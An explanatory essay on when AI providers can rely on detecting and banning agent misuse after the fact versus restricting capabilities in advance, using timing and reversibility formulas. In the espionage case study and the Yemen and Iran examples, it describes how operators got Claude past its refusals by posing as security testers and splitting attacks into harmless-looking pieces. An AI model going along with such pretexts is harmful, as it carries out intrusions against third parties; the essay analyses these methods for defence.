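# Speed and reversibility of harm: which misuse of AI agents can be caught after the fact, and which must be restricted in advance

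## What is the choice between restricting agents and policing their users?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account to carry out many steps towards a goal. The company that runs a commercial agent's model, called the provider, can see, refuse or cut off its use. A provider that wants to keep criminals from exploiting its agents has two broad options. It can limit in advance what agents may do and for whom, or it can leave agents free and police their users, by watching how people use the agents and closing the accounts of those who misuse them. Anthropic and OpenAI do some of both, so the practical question is which harms a provider can safely leave to policing.

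### Agents and misuse

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) required four properties of each of the 30 products it catalogued. Autonomy means the system does most of a task without continuous input from its user. Goal complexity means it can break a broad objective into parts, which the index tested by requiring at least three tool calls in a row without help. Environmental interaction means it can change things on a computer, not only converse. Generality means it copes with vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks. Environmental interaction matters most for misuse. A chatbot that writes malicious code does harm only once a person runs the code, as Staufer and colleagues point out, whereas an agent can itself break into a website.

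*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". This excludes accidents and incompetence, so it covers a person who sends an agent to wipe a rival's files but not an agent that wipes its owner's files by mistake. Anderljung and Hazell concede that "harmful" is contestable and keep to cases that large parts of society would condemn. Fraud and computer break-ins are easy to classify this way, but political propaganda is harder.

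Agents differ from earlier software in how much they do in response to one instruction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's agent, which is used mostly for programming. A single instruction set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it.

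People don't necessarily check each action either. Claude Code asks its user to approve every step by default, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Among agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Involvement is lower on complex tasks partly because approving steps one at a time gets harder as their number grows.

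Approval prompts protect users from an agent's mistakes, but they would do little against misuse, because a user who wants the harm can approve it. Apart from the user, only the provider observes the agent's operation directly.

### One misuse, from request to harm

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation against roughly 30 organisations. The company detected it in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. A provider can intervene in such an operation at five points: before the user has access, at the request, at each action, after the session, and after the harm.

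The spies first needed accounts. A provider can check identities at sign-up or block whole regions, and Anthropic refuses service in some countries. Determined users find ways around these controls. The propagandists described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, reached Claude through foreign phone numbers, rotated accounts and services that masked their location.

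A human operator then entered a target. Claude's developers had trained it to refuse harmful work, but the operators persuaded it to attack by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing a client's defences.

From there the agent did 80 to 90% of the work. The operators' own software split the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and each looked legitimate on its own. In one sequence the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and human review took two to ten minutes. In another it logged in with stolen credentials, copied a database of user accounts, created a hidden account for later access and sorted the data by intelligence value. That took two to six hours, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on it. At this stage a provider can block individual actions or limit their number. The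 campaign peaked at several operations per second, so a limit might have slowed it, though legitimate automated testing also runs fast.

Anthropic eventually detected the group because its activity was so persistent. It spent the next ten days mapping the operation from its records and banning accounts as investigators identified them. It also warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. A provider can do little more once harm has occurred. A handful of the intrusions had succeeded, and there were signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. Those teams may not have needed Claude.

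### The instruments

A prior restriction is any limit that applies before an action happens. Anderljung and Hazell describe several, and Clifford, in *Preventing AI Misuse*, a survey from the period of OpenAI's GPT-4 model, adds others. The main ones are these:

- Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, at the price of some refusals of harmless ones.
- Data filtering removes harmful material before training, so that the model never learns from it.
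- Input and output filters screen each request or each answer and block those that look dangerous.
- Identity checks compare customers with lists of known offenders. Trusted access goes further and gives risky capabilities only to people whose identity and purpose the provider has checked.
- Permission limits fix which tools, files or accounts an agent may touch.
- Rate limits and spending caps bound how much an agent can do, or pay out, in a given time.

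Detection after the fact means finding misuse from records once the agent has acted, while letting actions go ahead in the meantime. Enforcement of this kind runs through a sequence of steps:

- Logging keeps a record of requests, actions and the accounts behind them.
- Automated flags pick out suspicious records. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with fingerprints of known material. Users and outside investigators send in tips as well.
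- Human investigation settles what a flag means, because, as OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* notes, automated systems can catch a signal and miss the intent.
- An account ban ends the user's access. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* puts the company's bans for the first half of 2026 at 11.4 million accounts, for violations of every kind. Of 398,000 appeals, 42,000 succeeded, or about one in ten.
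- A warning to victims or police addresses the part of the harm that lies outside the provider's service.

Banning a user and warning others about them are separate decisions, and a provider can do one without the other. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in June 2025 after an automated flag and a human review, but it did not tell the police because the reviewers saw no credible and imminent plan of violence. About eight months later, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), that user killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. The ban had closed the user's account, but only a warning could have brought in people able to act outside ChatGPT. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company would now refer such an account under its revised rules.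 The case involved a chatbot, not an agent, and nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the killings.

The two policies partly overlap. Banning a user restricts in advance whatever they planned to do next, but it comes after the harm that exposed them, and that first harm presents most of the difficulty.

### Why a provider might prefer enforcement

Honest users gain most from policing after the fact. Someone who asks an agent for the most effective way into a particular network may be a criminal or a security tester hired by the network's owner. Refusing the request turns both away. The spies of 2025 got past Claude's training because real testers make such requests every day. A provider that polices users afterwards can let the tester work undisturbed while it waits for evidence that distinguishes the two.

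Much of that evidence exists only in the history of an account. Anthropic found that a group in northern Yemen had used Claude to write missile guidance software, spreading the work over many sessions so that none of them showed its purpose. In an Iranian case from the same investigations, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less well once the user broke the work into harmless-looking pieces. An investigator with several weeks of records can put such pieces together, while a filter that judges each one alone has little evidence of their purpose.

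That advantage has limits. Anthropic has no reliable way to group the separate requests that arrive from other companies' software into sessions, so for much agent traffic it has only a record of single actions. The operators may also have used another company's model for part of the job. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that they sometimes use different models at different stages.

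The obvious objection to relying on enforcement is that some harm is done before anyone investigates. Anthropic reports that in one of the 2026 cases, criminals went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Enforcement that follows a ten-day investigation may protect later victims, but it comes too late to protect the first.

### When limits on capability are warranted

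Anderljung and Hazell gave an early general answer to the question of when to restrict. They divide misuse into a chain. Somebody acquires the necessary capabilities and carries out the misuse; the misuse then causes harm by some route; afterwards society responds. An intervention can take hold at any of these stages, and nearly all of them hinder good uses along with bad ones, which the two authors call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They put it as a product of two ratios:

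Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of honest uses caught) × (average effect on a misuse ÷ average effect on an honest use)

This product is the harm an intervention prevents divided by the good it destroys, so a result above 1 favours intervening. (One sentence in the paper inverts the fraction that defines targetedness, but the formula is correct.) As an invented example, suppose one task in 10,000 is a misuse, and a misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as an honest task does good. The value ratio is then about 0.1. Withdrawing the agent from everybody stops good and bad tasks alike, so its targetedness is 1 and the product is about 0.1, which fails the test. A filter that stops 90% of misuses and 1% of honest tasks has a targetedness of 90, so the product is about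 9 and it passes.

Limits on capability tend to be poorly targeted because they apply before anyone knows what the user will do. For that reason Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary of their own paper, prefer later interventions wherever those suffice. They would restrict capabilities when the potential harm is especially large, when later measures do not work well enough alone, or when a restriction can leave legitimate use unaffected. The case for restriction grows stronger as more of these conditions hold.

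In 2021 two researchers reversed the scoring in a drug-discovery model, and within hours it had listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules. Anderljung and Hazell favour controlling access to such models because chemical attacks are hard to defend against and punishment comes too late. They are more hesitant about blocking spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one recipient), because a deceptive email looks much like a marketing email. They suggest logging suspicious requests and investigating users who make them persistently.

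The argument predates today's agents. In early 2023, the systems under discussion mostly produced text, images or lists of molecules, and a person had to do the rest. An agent can also carry out later steps, such as delivering the exploit it has written. This gives the provider better evidence for enforcement, because it can see actions as well as text. But the time between obtaining a capability and using it, when someone else might have noticed, can shrink to hours.

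It also puts more weight on the condition that later measures fall short. Anderljung and Hazell illustrate this condition with nuclear weapons but leave it fairly general. For agents, it becomes three tests: speed, reversibility and continuing dependence.

A harm's speed is the time it takes to complete after the first sign the provider could see, compared with the time the provider needs to recognise that sign and stop the agent.

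Reversibility is the share of a completed harm that someone can still undo or compensate for. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions, Anthropic judged only 0.8% irreversible. This figure offers limited reassurance, because a model made the judgments and assessed each action in isolation, and a series of individually reversible steps can still add up to a theft.

Continuing dependence refers to whether the wrongdoer still needs the agent when the ban takes effect. A customer in Mali, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to engineer a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covered about 25 million SIM cards and ran on local models, so when Anthropic banned the account, the design work on Claude stopped but the platform stayed in service.

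## When does detection come in time to stop a harm?

Security engineers have long written the test of speed as an inequality between times, and with small changes it works for AI agents too.

### Time-based security

Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, proposed that defenders of computer networks measure security in units of time, and he expanded the idea into a book in 1999. Most defenders relied on barriers such as firewalls and passwords. Schwartau's complaint was that nobody knew how long those barriers would hold, whereas anyone can time an alarm and the people who answer it. His basic formula is:

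P > D + R

Protection time (P) is how long a system's barriers delay an attacker. The system is secure if P is longer than the time it takes to detect the attack (D) plus the time it takes to react (R).

Schwartau illustrates the formula with a jewellery shop. One hammer blow breaks the window, so the protection time P is zero. Sensors detect the breaking glass within about a second, which is D. The response, R, begins with the alarm taking 20 seconds to dial the police. They need 20 seconds to check that the call is genuine and another 20 to send a car, which arrives one to four minutes later. Careful robbers plan for the fastest response, which is two minutes. D + R is then 121 seconds, and since P is zero, the inequality fails. The sum still gives the exposure time, during which the robbers can work undisturbed. The owner can estimate how much they could carry off in two minutes and decide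 whether that loss is bearable.

His network example works the same way. A very good detector recognises an attack in 10 seconds. The alert takes two minutes to reach the staff on duty, they take five minutes to get to where they can act, and the repair takes another two. The intruder therefore has 9 minutes and 10 seconds, almost all of it after detection. In some organisations the alert alone could take 64 hours, from Friday at five to Monday at nine. Schwartau thought reaction was the most important part of the formula and the one companies most neglected.

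In *A Personal Message from the Author*, Schneier writes that he concluded in April 1999 that detection and response mattered as much as prevention, and that security exists to shorten the period of exposure.

### The same test for a provider

For an AI provider, the counterpart of protection time is the time to harm, T. It runs from the first sign of misuse that the provider could see to the moment the harm is complete. Detection time, D, runs from that first sign until the provider recognises it as misuse. Response time, R, runs from recognition to an effective stop, such as a block on the agent's next action. Together they make up the latency, L. Enforcement prevents the harm when:

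T > L, where L = D + R

Schwartau's P measures the resistance of a barrier, whereas T covers anything that takes the wrongdoer time, including waiting for a victim to answer an email or for a bank to open. A provider may therefore have weeks to act even if it has built no barrier. It can also lengthen T deliberately, for example with a rate limit, so a mild restriction imposed in advance sometimes makes enforcement workable.

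T is measured from the first visible sign of misuse because the final act often takes almost no time. Suppose a thief has an agent map a company's payroll system on Monday, test stolen passwords on Wednesday and redirect the salaries on Friday. T is four days, so a provider that needs two days to act stops the theft. If T were measured from the start of the redirection, which takes two minutes, no investigator could be quick enough.

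Moving the start of the clock adds the same four days to T and to L, so it does not change which event comes first. But when T is counted from the first visible sign, it is the longest latency with which the provider could still have prevented the harm. Starting even earlier, when the thief bought the passwords from another criminal, would include time in which the provider had nothing to detect.

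Early signs of misuse tend to be weak. An agent that maps a payroll system on Monday may be working for an auditor, and the provider may have no good reason to suspect theft until the stolen passwords appear on Wednesday. So a long T often comes with a long D.

Detection stops a harm only if a response follows in time. *When to Invest in Security* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) opens with an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot who hijacked his own flight in February 2014 and told ground control that he was heading for Geneva. Although the authorities then knew about the hijacking, the Swiss Air Force provided no escort, because the plane landed at 6:02 on a Monday morning and the air force did not operate before eight. A provider whose automated system flags misuse overnight has the same problem if the people who can confirm a flag and order a ban don't arrive until nine.

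### When the times are uncertain

A provider does not know in advance how long a given misuse will take to do harm, or how long its staff will take to recognise the misuse. Both times vary from case to case, so the practical question is how often staff recognise misuse before it does harm.

The answer is simple if the two times are independent and each follows an exponential distribution. This is the pattern of waiting for an event that is equally likely to happen in any given minute, however long one has already waited. Short waits are common and very long ones occur now and then. If τ is the mean of T and δ the mean of L, then:

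Chance of stopping the harm = τ ÷ (τ + δ)

This follows if the harm completes at a rate of 1/τ per hour and the provider's stop arrives at a rate of 1/δ per hour. The chance that the stop comes first is its share of the combined rate, (1/δ) ÷ (1/τ + 1/δ), which simplifies to τ ÷ (τ + δ).

If a harm takes three hours on average, about as long as the cloud takeover that Anthropic reported, and the provider's mean latency is 24 hours, the chance of stopping the harm is 3 ÷ (3 + 24), or 11%. If a scheme takes 180 days on average and the provider's mean latency is ten days, the chance is 180 ÷ (180 + 10), or 95%.

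The chance that detection comes in time depends only on the ratio of mean latency to mean time to harm. For a 90% chance, the mean latency must be at most a ninth of the mean time to harm, or 20 minutes for the three-hour attack. Halving the latency for that attack from 24 hours to 12 raises the chance only from 11% to 20%. In the slow case, halving it from ten days to five adds about three percentage points to a chance that is already high. Faster investigation helps most when latency and time to harm are similar. If they are equal, halving the latency raises the chance from 50% to 67%.

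The 11% also depends heavily on how the times are assumed to vary, because it comes mostly from cases in which the provider happens to recognise the misuse within an hour or two. If every investigation took exactly 24 hours, while the time to harm still varied around an average of three hours, the chance of success would fall to about one in 3,000. In the slow case, the result stays at 95% even if every investigation takes exactly ten days. A provider can therefore trust the formula more for slow harms than for fast ones, and if its staff never act in less than a day, it should treat the 11% as roughly zero.

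### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the provider eventually recognises every case of misuse. If it recognises only a share q of cases, the chance of stopping a harm becomes q × τ ÷ (τ + δ), where δ is now the mean latency in the cases it recognises. A provider that misses half of all misuse stops 47% of the slow schemes in the example instead of 95%, and quicker investigation cannot raise that figure above 50%.

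Attackers also adapt to the defence. A group that learns that the provider takes ten days to detect misuse can compress a 180-day scheme into ten, which cuts the provider's chance of detecting it in time from 95% to 50%. But intense activity is easier to notice, and Anthropic caught spies in 2025 because their activity was persistent. An attacker can instead spread the work over more time and more accounts, which lengthens both T and L. If both double, their ratio and the provider's chance stay the same, so slowing down helps the attacker only when it delays recognition by a larger factor than it delays the harm. In either case, T and L are no longer independent, and averages from past cases may not hold for the next one.

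A different error arises when the agent has already handed over its help. Suppose the 180-day scheme needs the agent only for a design, which it delivers after two days on average. A ban after ten days leaves the wrongdoer free to carry on without the agent. The chance of a useful ban therefore depends on the two days until delivery, and is 2 ÷ (2 + 10), or 17%.

Finally, the formula treats a harm as all or nothing. Spying is an example of one that continues for as long as the intruder stays inside. Farhang and Grossklags model this kind of contest as a game in which an attacker tries to seize a system at regular intervals and a defender checks it at regular intervals. They assume, pessimistically, that the defender cannot detect an attack still in progress. If the checks are frequent enough, the attacker's average share of the time is:

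(half the interval between checks + detection time + reaction time) ÷ interval between attacks

If an attack comes every 100 days, the defender checks every 20 days, and detection and reaction take five days each, the attacker controls the system 20% of the time. The length of time the barrier delays the attacker no longer appears in the expression, so under these conditions a slightly stronger barrier doesn't help the defender, while faster detection and reaction directly reduce the attacker's time in control. By the same expression, a provider that reviews records in weekly batches adds an average of three and a half days to its latency.

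### Alarms and guards

Engineers who protect buildings routinely apply the timing test. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets guidance for nuclear sites, divides physical protection into detection, delay and response. In its *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2025), detection is complete only when somebody has assessed the cause of an alarm. The chance of detection is the chance that a sensor registers the intruder multiplied by the chance that the assessment is right. An AI provider's automated flag corresponds to the sensor and its human review to the assessment, so a flag that nobody has reviewed does not yet count as detection.

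A barrier helps guards stop an intruder only if it delays the intruder after a sensor has detected them. Betts (1990), in *Intrusion Detection Misconception*, states this rule for each layer of a building. The sensor must detect the intruder before the layer gives way, or the time spent breaking through it doesn't help the guards. If a vault door takes an hour to drill but the only sensor is inside the vault, that hour gives the guards no time to respond. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, an American military design handbook, therefore times both the intruder and the guards from the moment a sensor triggers.

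Another set of American military criteria, *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), gives figures for a worked case. An intruder climbs a fence in 8 to 10 seconds, crosses open ground, breaks through an outer door in one to two minutes and a hardened inner door in two to four, and then needs three minutes in the room. The nominal total is 8 minutes 39 seconds, which is consistent with using the midpoint of each range and allowing a minute for the open ground. Suppose each barrier's alarm sounds as the barrier gives way, and guards need five minutes to arrive.

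| Alarm | Delay left when it sounds | Do the guards arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | 8 min 30 s | Yes |
| Outer door | 6 min | Yes |
| Inner door | 3 min | No |
| Movement in the room | Under 3 min | No |

The critical detection point is the last point at which an alarm leaves the guards enough time to stop the burglary. Here it is the outer door. Sensors further in may help the police reconstruct the burglary, but their alarms come too late to prevent it. If the guards moved to a post seven minutes away, the critical detection point would shift out to the fence, and an alarm from the outer door would also come too late.

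The payroll thief's scheme has such a point too. If the provider needs one day to confirm a case and cut the agent off, it must recognise the theft by Thursday. The password test on Wednesday is then the last sign that comes early enough to protect the salaries, and investigators have a day to interpret it. Detecting the Friday transfer more reliably would improve the provider's statistics but would not protect this victim.

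Guards' and intruders' times vary as well. Tsvetkov proposes simulating both for each scenario at a nuclear site, finding the critical detection point, and then calculating the probability that the guards' response after that point takes longer than the intruders need. Under the IAEA's guidance, an analyst should judge a site by its most vulnerable path, the route on which guards are least likely to interrupt an intruder, because a capable intruder may choose it. For an AI provider, the most vulnerable path may run through other companies' software, where the provider often sees only single requests. Catching misuse quickly on its own app gives little protection if wrongdoers can use that software instead.

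### Deadlines for nuclear inspectors

Nuclear safeguards apply the same reasoning over weeks and months. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear plants to detect whether a state has diverted material towards a bomb. In the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA wrote that the time allowed for detecting a diversion should roughly match the "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. It set a detection time goal for each class of material.

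| Class of material | Estimated conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-use, unirradiated: plutonium or highly enriched uranium, fresh | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as compounds or mixtures | One month |
| Direct-use, irradiated: the same materials inside spent fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Indirect-use: natural or low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

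Direct-use material can go into a weapon without further enrichment or transmutation in a reactor. The estimates assume that a state has already built the necessary plants, tested the processes and assembled every non-nuclear part of the bomb. An AI provider could be similarly cautious and assume that a wrongdoer already has everything except what the agent supplies.

The goals applied to states for which the agency had not concluded that all nuclear activity was peaceful. Where it had reached that conclusion, it could allow more time for detection. The agency also set separate planning values for the probability of detecting a diversion at all, 90% where it wanted a high probability and 20% where a low one was enough. These values correspond to q in the formula above. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) describes a long-running disagreement about whether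 to put more effort into making detection earlier or more sensitive.

For metal, the detection goal of one month is at least about three times the estimated conversion time of seven to ten days. Cochran (2005) criticizes this gap in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Cochran accepts the conversion estimate, noting that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A state that diverted metal just after an inspection could therefore finish its weapon parts well before the deadline for detecting the diversion.

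Cochran also objects that the response would be too slow even if inspectors met a ten-day deadline. Agency staff would have to report to their board, the board to the UN Security Council, and governments would then have to apply enough pressure to make the state stop. Cochran argues that a month is too short for that, let alone ten days. The proposed remedy is to stop relying on detection for this class of material and forbid states without nuclear weapons to hold a bomb's worth of it. This case for prior restriction rests entirely on timing, because when the harm can be completed before any realistic response, control has to apply to possession.

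The drawback of this remedy is that it would also bar states with legitimate civilian uses, and Cochran extends it to enrichment and reprocessing plants. The timing argument alone does not settle whether the remedy is worth that drawback, but it does show that better inspections alone could not make detection early enough.

Even the published goals were hard to meet. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, reports that in 2000 the IAEA fully met its timeliness goals for direct-use material at 85% of facilities and partly met them at another 7%. The IAEA has since moved towards plans tailored to each state. The 2022 edition of its glossary keeps the conversion times but redefines detection time as the time available to detect a step on the way to a weapon. The new definition is close to T, whereas the 2001 definition described a limit on D.

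### What old break-in records can show

A provider that wants to apply the test needs real values for T, D and R. Farhang and Grossklags looked for them in the VERIS Community Database, a collection of 5,856 publicly disclosed data breaches up to 2016. Of the 1,795 breaches that involved hacking or malicious software, 473 had timing information beyond the incident date, and only 150 had an exact time from break-in to discovery.

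Discovery in those 150 cases took 198 days on average, with a range from ten hours to six years. The average is a poor guide to the typical case. The six-year entry alone raises it by about 13 days, and Farhang and Grossklags doubt that its recorded date is right. The spread also allows a rough check on the exponential pattern behind τ ÷ (τ + δ):

| Time since break-in | Discovered in the sample | Expected from an exponential pattern with the same mean |
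|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 23% | 10% |
| 60 days | 33% | 26% |
| 198 days | 72% | 63% |

Victims discovered more break-ins early than the exponential pattern predicts, and a few extremely late discoveries pulled up the mean. A defender who had 20 days to act and relied on the mean would expect to discover one break-in in ten in that time, but would have discovered nearly one in four. Providers would do better to keep the whole distribution of their detection delays than a single average.

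Reaction times are less certain. Farhang and Grossklags found 58 usable values for containment time, averaging about ten days. The database defines containment time as starting at the original break-in, but many entries show containment ending before discovery, which is impossible under that definition. The researchers suspect that many companies reported only the time they spent on recovery.

Five entries in the database gave exact values for the time intruders took to remove data, the closest measure of T: two days, two days, seven days, two weeks and two months. Four of those entries also gave an exact discovery time, and in all four the data had been removed before anyone noticed. Even taken at face value, this is weak evidence, because if early and late discovery were equally likely, all four would be late about once in 16 times.

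The way the cases were selected weakens this evidence further. An entry has a removal time only if the intruder removed something, so the five cases could not include a defender who stopped an intruder in time. The times also reflect what victims noticed on their own networks before AI agents did such work, and a provider watching its own agent would see different signs. The records therefore can't be used to estimate how often detection comes in time, but they do show that four victims detected the intruder too late, by between three days and about ten months.

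## What makes a harm irreversible, and can actions be made undoable?

How much late detection matters depends on how much of the completed harm someone can still undo. A company that finds its database wiped has detected the attack too late to stop it, but if last night's backup is intact, the company may lose only a day's work.

### Degrees of reversibility

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by how fully a user who changes their mind can undo them. Reading a file changes nothing. Deleting a newly created file exactly reverses its creation. Booking a ticket has no exact inverse, but the traveller can cancel it for a fee. The paper classes settled payments and the deletion of unique data with no backup as irreversible.

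For harms, it helps to ask what the victim gets back:

- Exact undo returns the victim to where they started. An intruder's agent deletes a folder, and the owner restores it from a complete backup.
- Repair at a cost gives the victim the thing itself, at a price. An agent scrambles the settings of a company's servers, and engineers spend a week rebuilding them.
- Compensation without restoration gives the victim something else of value. An agent erases the only copies of a photographer's pictures, and an insurer pays for them.
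- Some harms have no remedy. Nobody can make a leaked secret secret again, recall know-how that has spread, or bring back the dead.

A single task can include both reversible and irreversible actions. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a holiday. If the plan falls through, the customer can get a refund on the flight and cancel the hotel for a fee, but nobody can recall the confirmation email. Similarly, if an intruder copies customer records and then deletes them, restoring a backup reverses the deletion but not the copying.

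### Why disclosure is irreversible

When someone copies a secret, the harm is that they now know or hold it, even though the owner still has every file. A backup can restore the owner's machines, but undoing the disclosure would also require removing the secret from every recipient's machines and memory. The owner usually cannot list the recipients, because each of them can make and share further copies without touching the original. The owner also has no way to check a thief's promise to delete the data.

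*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) also argues that agent software in general cannot undo an outside party's reaction to something an agent has done, even with a compensating action. The remaining control is to decide in advance whether and when outsiders can see the agent's action.

Owners can make some secrets useless after they leak. A company can change a stolen password in minutes, and the thief's copy then stops working, although the change doesn't undo anything the thief has already done. This works only for secrets that the owner can replace. Patients cannot change their medical histories, and nobody can change the chemistry that makes a molecule toxic.

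### The recovery share

The recovery share, ρ, is the fraction of a completed harm that someone can still undo or make good, after subtracting the cost of doing so. If permanently losing a wiped database would cost a company $100,000, and restoring it costs $10,000 in staff time and lost work, ρ is 0.9.

The recovery share usually falls with time, as old backups expire, staff build new work on corrupted data, and recipients open their messages. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line that takes instructions in plain language, proposes that online services tell an agent how it could undo each request. Some services would allow an undo only before a deadline, some would reverse the action but keep the payment, and others would offer no undo. If one service relied on several others, the earliest deadline would apply to the whole request.

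For some actions, ρ drops immediately. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) studied errors that AI agents had made in simulated applications and traced 30 of the runs step by step. In the nine cases where the study could establish exactly when repair became impossible, it was at the erroneous action itself. Another 14 errors were still fixable at the end of the run. A simulation contains no thief who spends money or passes on data, so it would miss much of the gradual decline in ρ. But the nine cases show that even a quick response sometimes recovers nothing.

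The recovery share combines with the timing test in a short formula. Let s be the chance that the provider stops a harm in time, which under the exponential assumptions above is τ ÷ (τ + δ). A timely stop averts the whole harm. Otherwise, with chance 1 − s, the harm completes and the victim recovers a share ρ. The average share of the harm averted is therefore:

b = s + (1 − s)ρ

Suppose the provider stops a fast attack in time in only one of ten cases, so s = 0.1. If the attack wipes a database and ρ is 0.9, then b = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. If it copies secrets and ρ is 0, then b = 0.1. The second attack leaves ten times as much harm, even though both are equally fast and the provider is equally slow to respond. Late detection of a fast attack can therefore be acceptable if the victim can undo the harm.

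The formula also shows that faster detection helps much more with the copied secrets than with the wiped database. Raising s from 0.1 to 0.5 raises b from 0.1 to 0.5 for the secrets, but only from 0.91 to 0.95 for the database.

Those sums hold ρ fixed. Suppose instead that it starts at ρ₀ when the harm completes and then decays exponentially, with a mean lifetime of λ. If the provider's latency is also exponential, with mean δ, the average recovery share in the late cases is:

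ρ = ρ₀ × λ ÷ (λ + δ)

This follows because an exponential wait has no memory. When the harm completes first, the provider still needs a further δ on average from that moment, and the recoverable part shrinks in the meantime. For the three-hour attack and the 24-hour latency used earlier, with ρ₀ at 0.9, the results are:

| Mean lifetime of the recoverable part (λ) | Average ρ | Share of harm averted (b) |
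|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 24 hours | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 10 days | 0.82 | 0.84 |

When ρ is falling, lower latency helps in two ways. Halving the latency to 12 hours raises the chance of stopping this attack only a little, but with a recoverable lifetime of 24 hours, it also raises the average ρ from 0.45 to 0.60. As a result, b rises from 0.51 to 0.68.

All this assumes that somebody starts the recovery as soon as the provider recognises the misuse. Banning the account does not reverse the damage, so the provider has to warn the victim or undo the agent's actions itself. If the provider recognises only a share q of cases, b is multiplied by q, unless victims notice the misuse themselves. People tend to notice missing files but are much less likely to notice that someone has copied them, so disclosure is often hard to detect as well as impossible to undo.

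### How software makes actions undoable

Engineers can raise ρ by preparing for an undo before the agent acts. They have several techniques:

- A snapshot saves the state of a system, so that the owner can return to it.
- Soft deletion hides a file or record and erases it only after a waiting period.
- A compensating transaction counteracts an earlier action, for example by cancelling a booking. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) recounts, the idea comes from Sagas, a database design that splits a long job into small transactions and gives each one an operation that undoes its side effects.
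- A staged commit keeps changes provisional and outgoing messages in a queue until the whole task has passed a check.
- Damage confinement limits what an agent can reach, for actions that have no undo.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal, *GoEX*, to build these into the software that runs agents. They argued that people can judge the result of an action more easily than the code that will produce it, so an agent could act first and let its user approve or reverse the outcome.

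GoEX offers two kinds of undo. In one, the model writes a reverse command for each action, and GoEX tests both in an isolated copy with a small mock database. In the other, GoEX uses the database's own transactions, or Git version control for files, to keep the old state until the user commits to the new one. Reverse commands let other people keep working on the same database, but the model may get them wrong. Keeping the old state guarantees that it can be restored, but reduces performance more. Patil and colleagues described a design and released its code, but did not measure how often an undo succeeded.

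GoEX relies on damage confinement for actions it cannot undo, such as sending email. It searches the user's request for the name of a service and gives the agent only the matching credentials, so an agent asked to send a Slack message gets no access to the user's bank. This limits the damage from a model's mistakes but would not stop a malicious user, who can name the bank in the request.

### What newer systems achieve

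Later systems have made local undo fast. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reported that its snapshots slowed work by 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per operation. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) cut the delay to milliseconds by saving only what has changed. It freezes the current layer of files and puts an empty one on top to hold later changes, and a rollback switches back to the old layer. It also saves the memory of running programs, because a program will malfunction if its memory refers to files that no longer exist. A snapshot took 10.83 milliseconds of work. A rollback took 1.86 milliseconds on average, compared with 425 and 644 milliseconds to restore two other sandboxes. Its developers built it for agents that try many solutions to a programming problem, but these figures suggest that delay need not limit undo on a machine the operator controls.

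Fast rollback also makes it possible to test a command before approving it. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the system runs a command on top of a snapshot, then decides whether to approve it based on its actual consequences. This adds about half a second if the command is approved and about one and a half seconds if it is blocked, because the system then has to restore the snapshot.

STRATUS, a 2025 system for repairing cloud services, records its agents' actions on a stack so that a separate undo agent can reverse them (*POLAR*, 2026). On two benchmarks, it fixed faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents, according to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026). That figure covers all successful repairs, so it does not show how much undo contributed.

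Staging can protect against some actions that rollback can't undo. Atomix lets an agent make refundable bookings immediately but holds emails and transfers until the task is complete. Mohammadi and colleagues tested it on 500 emails from tasks that later failed or that the system withdrew. Atomix sent none of them, while a system that relied on compensation alone sent 400, because it could cancel a booking but not unsend an email. Both systems delivered all of another 500 emails that should have gone out.

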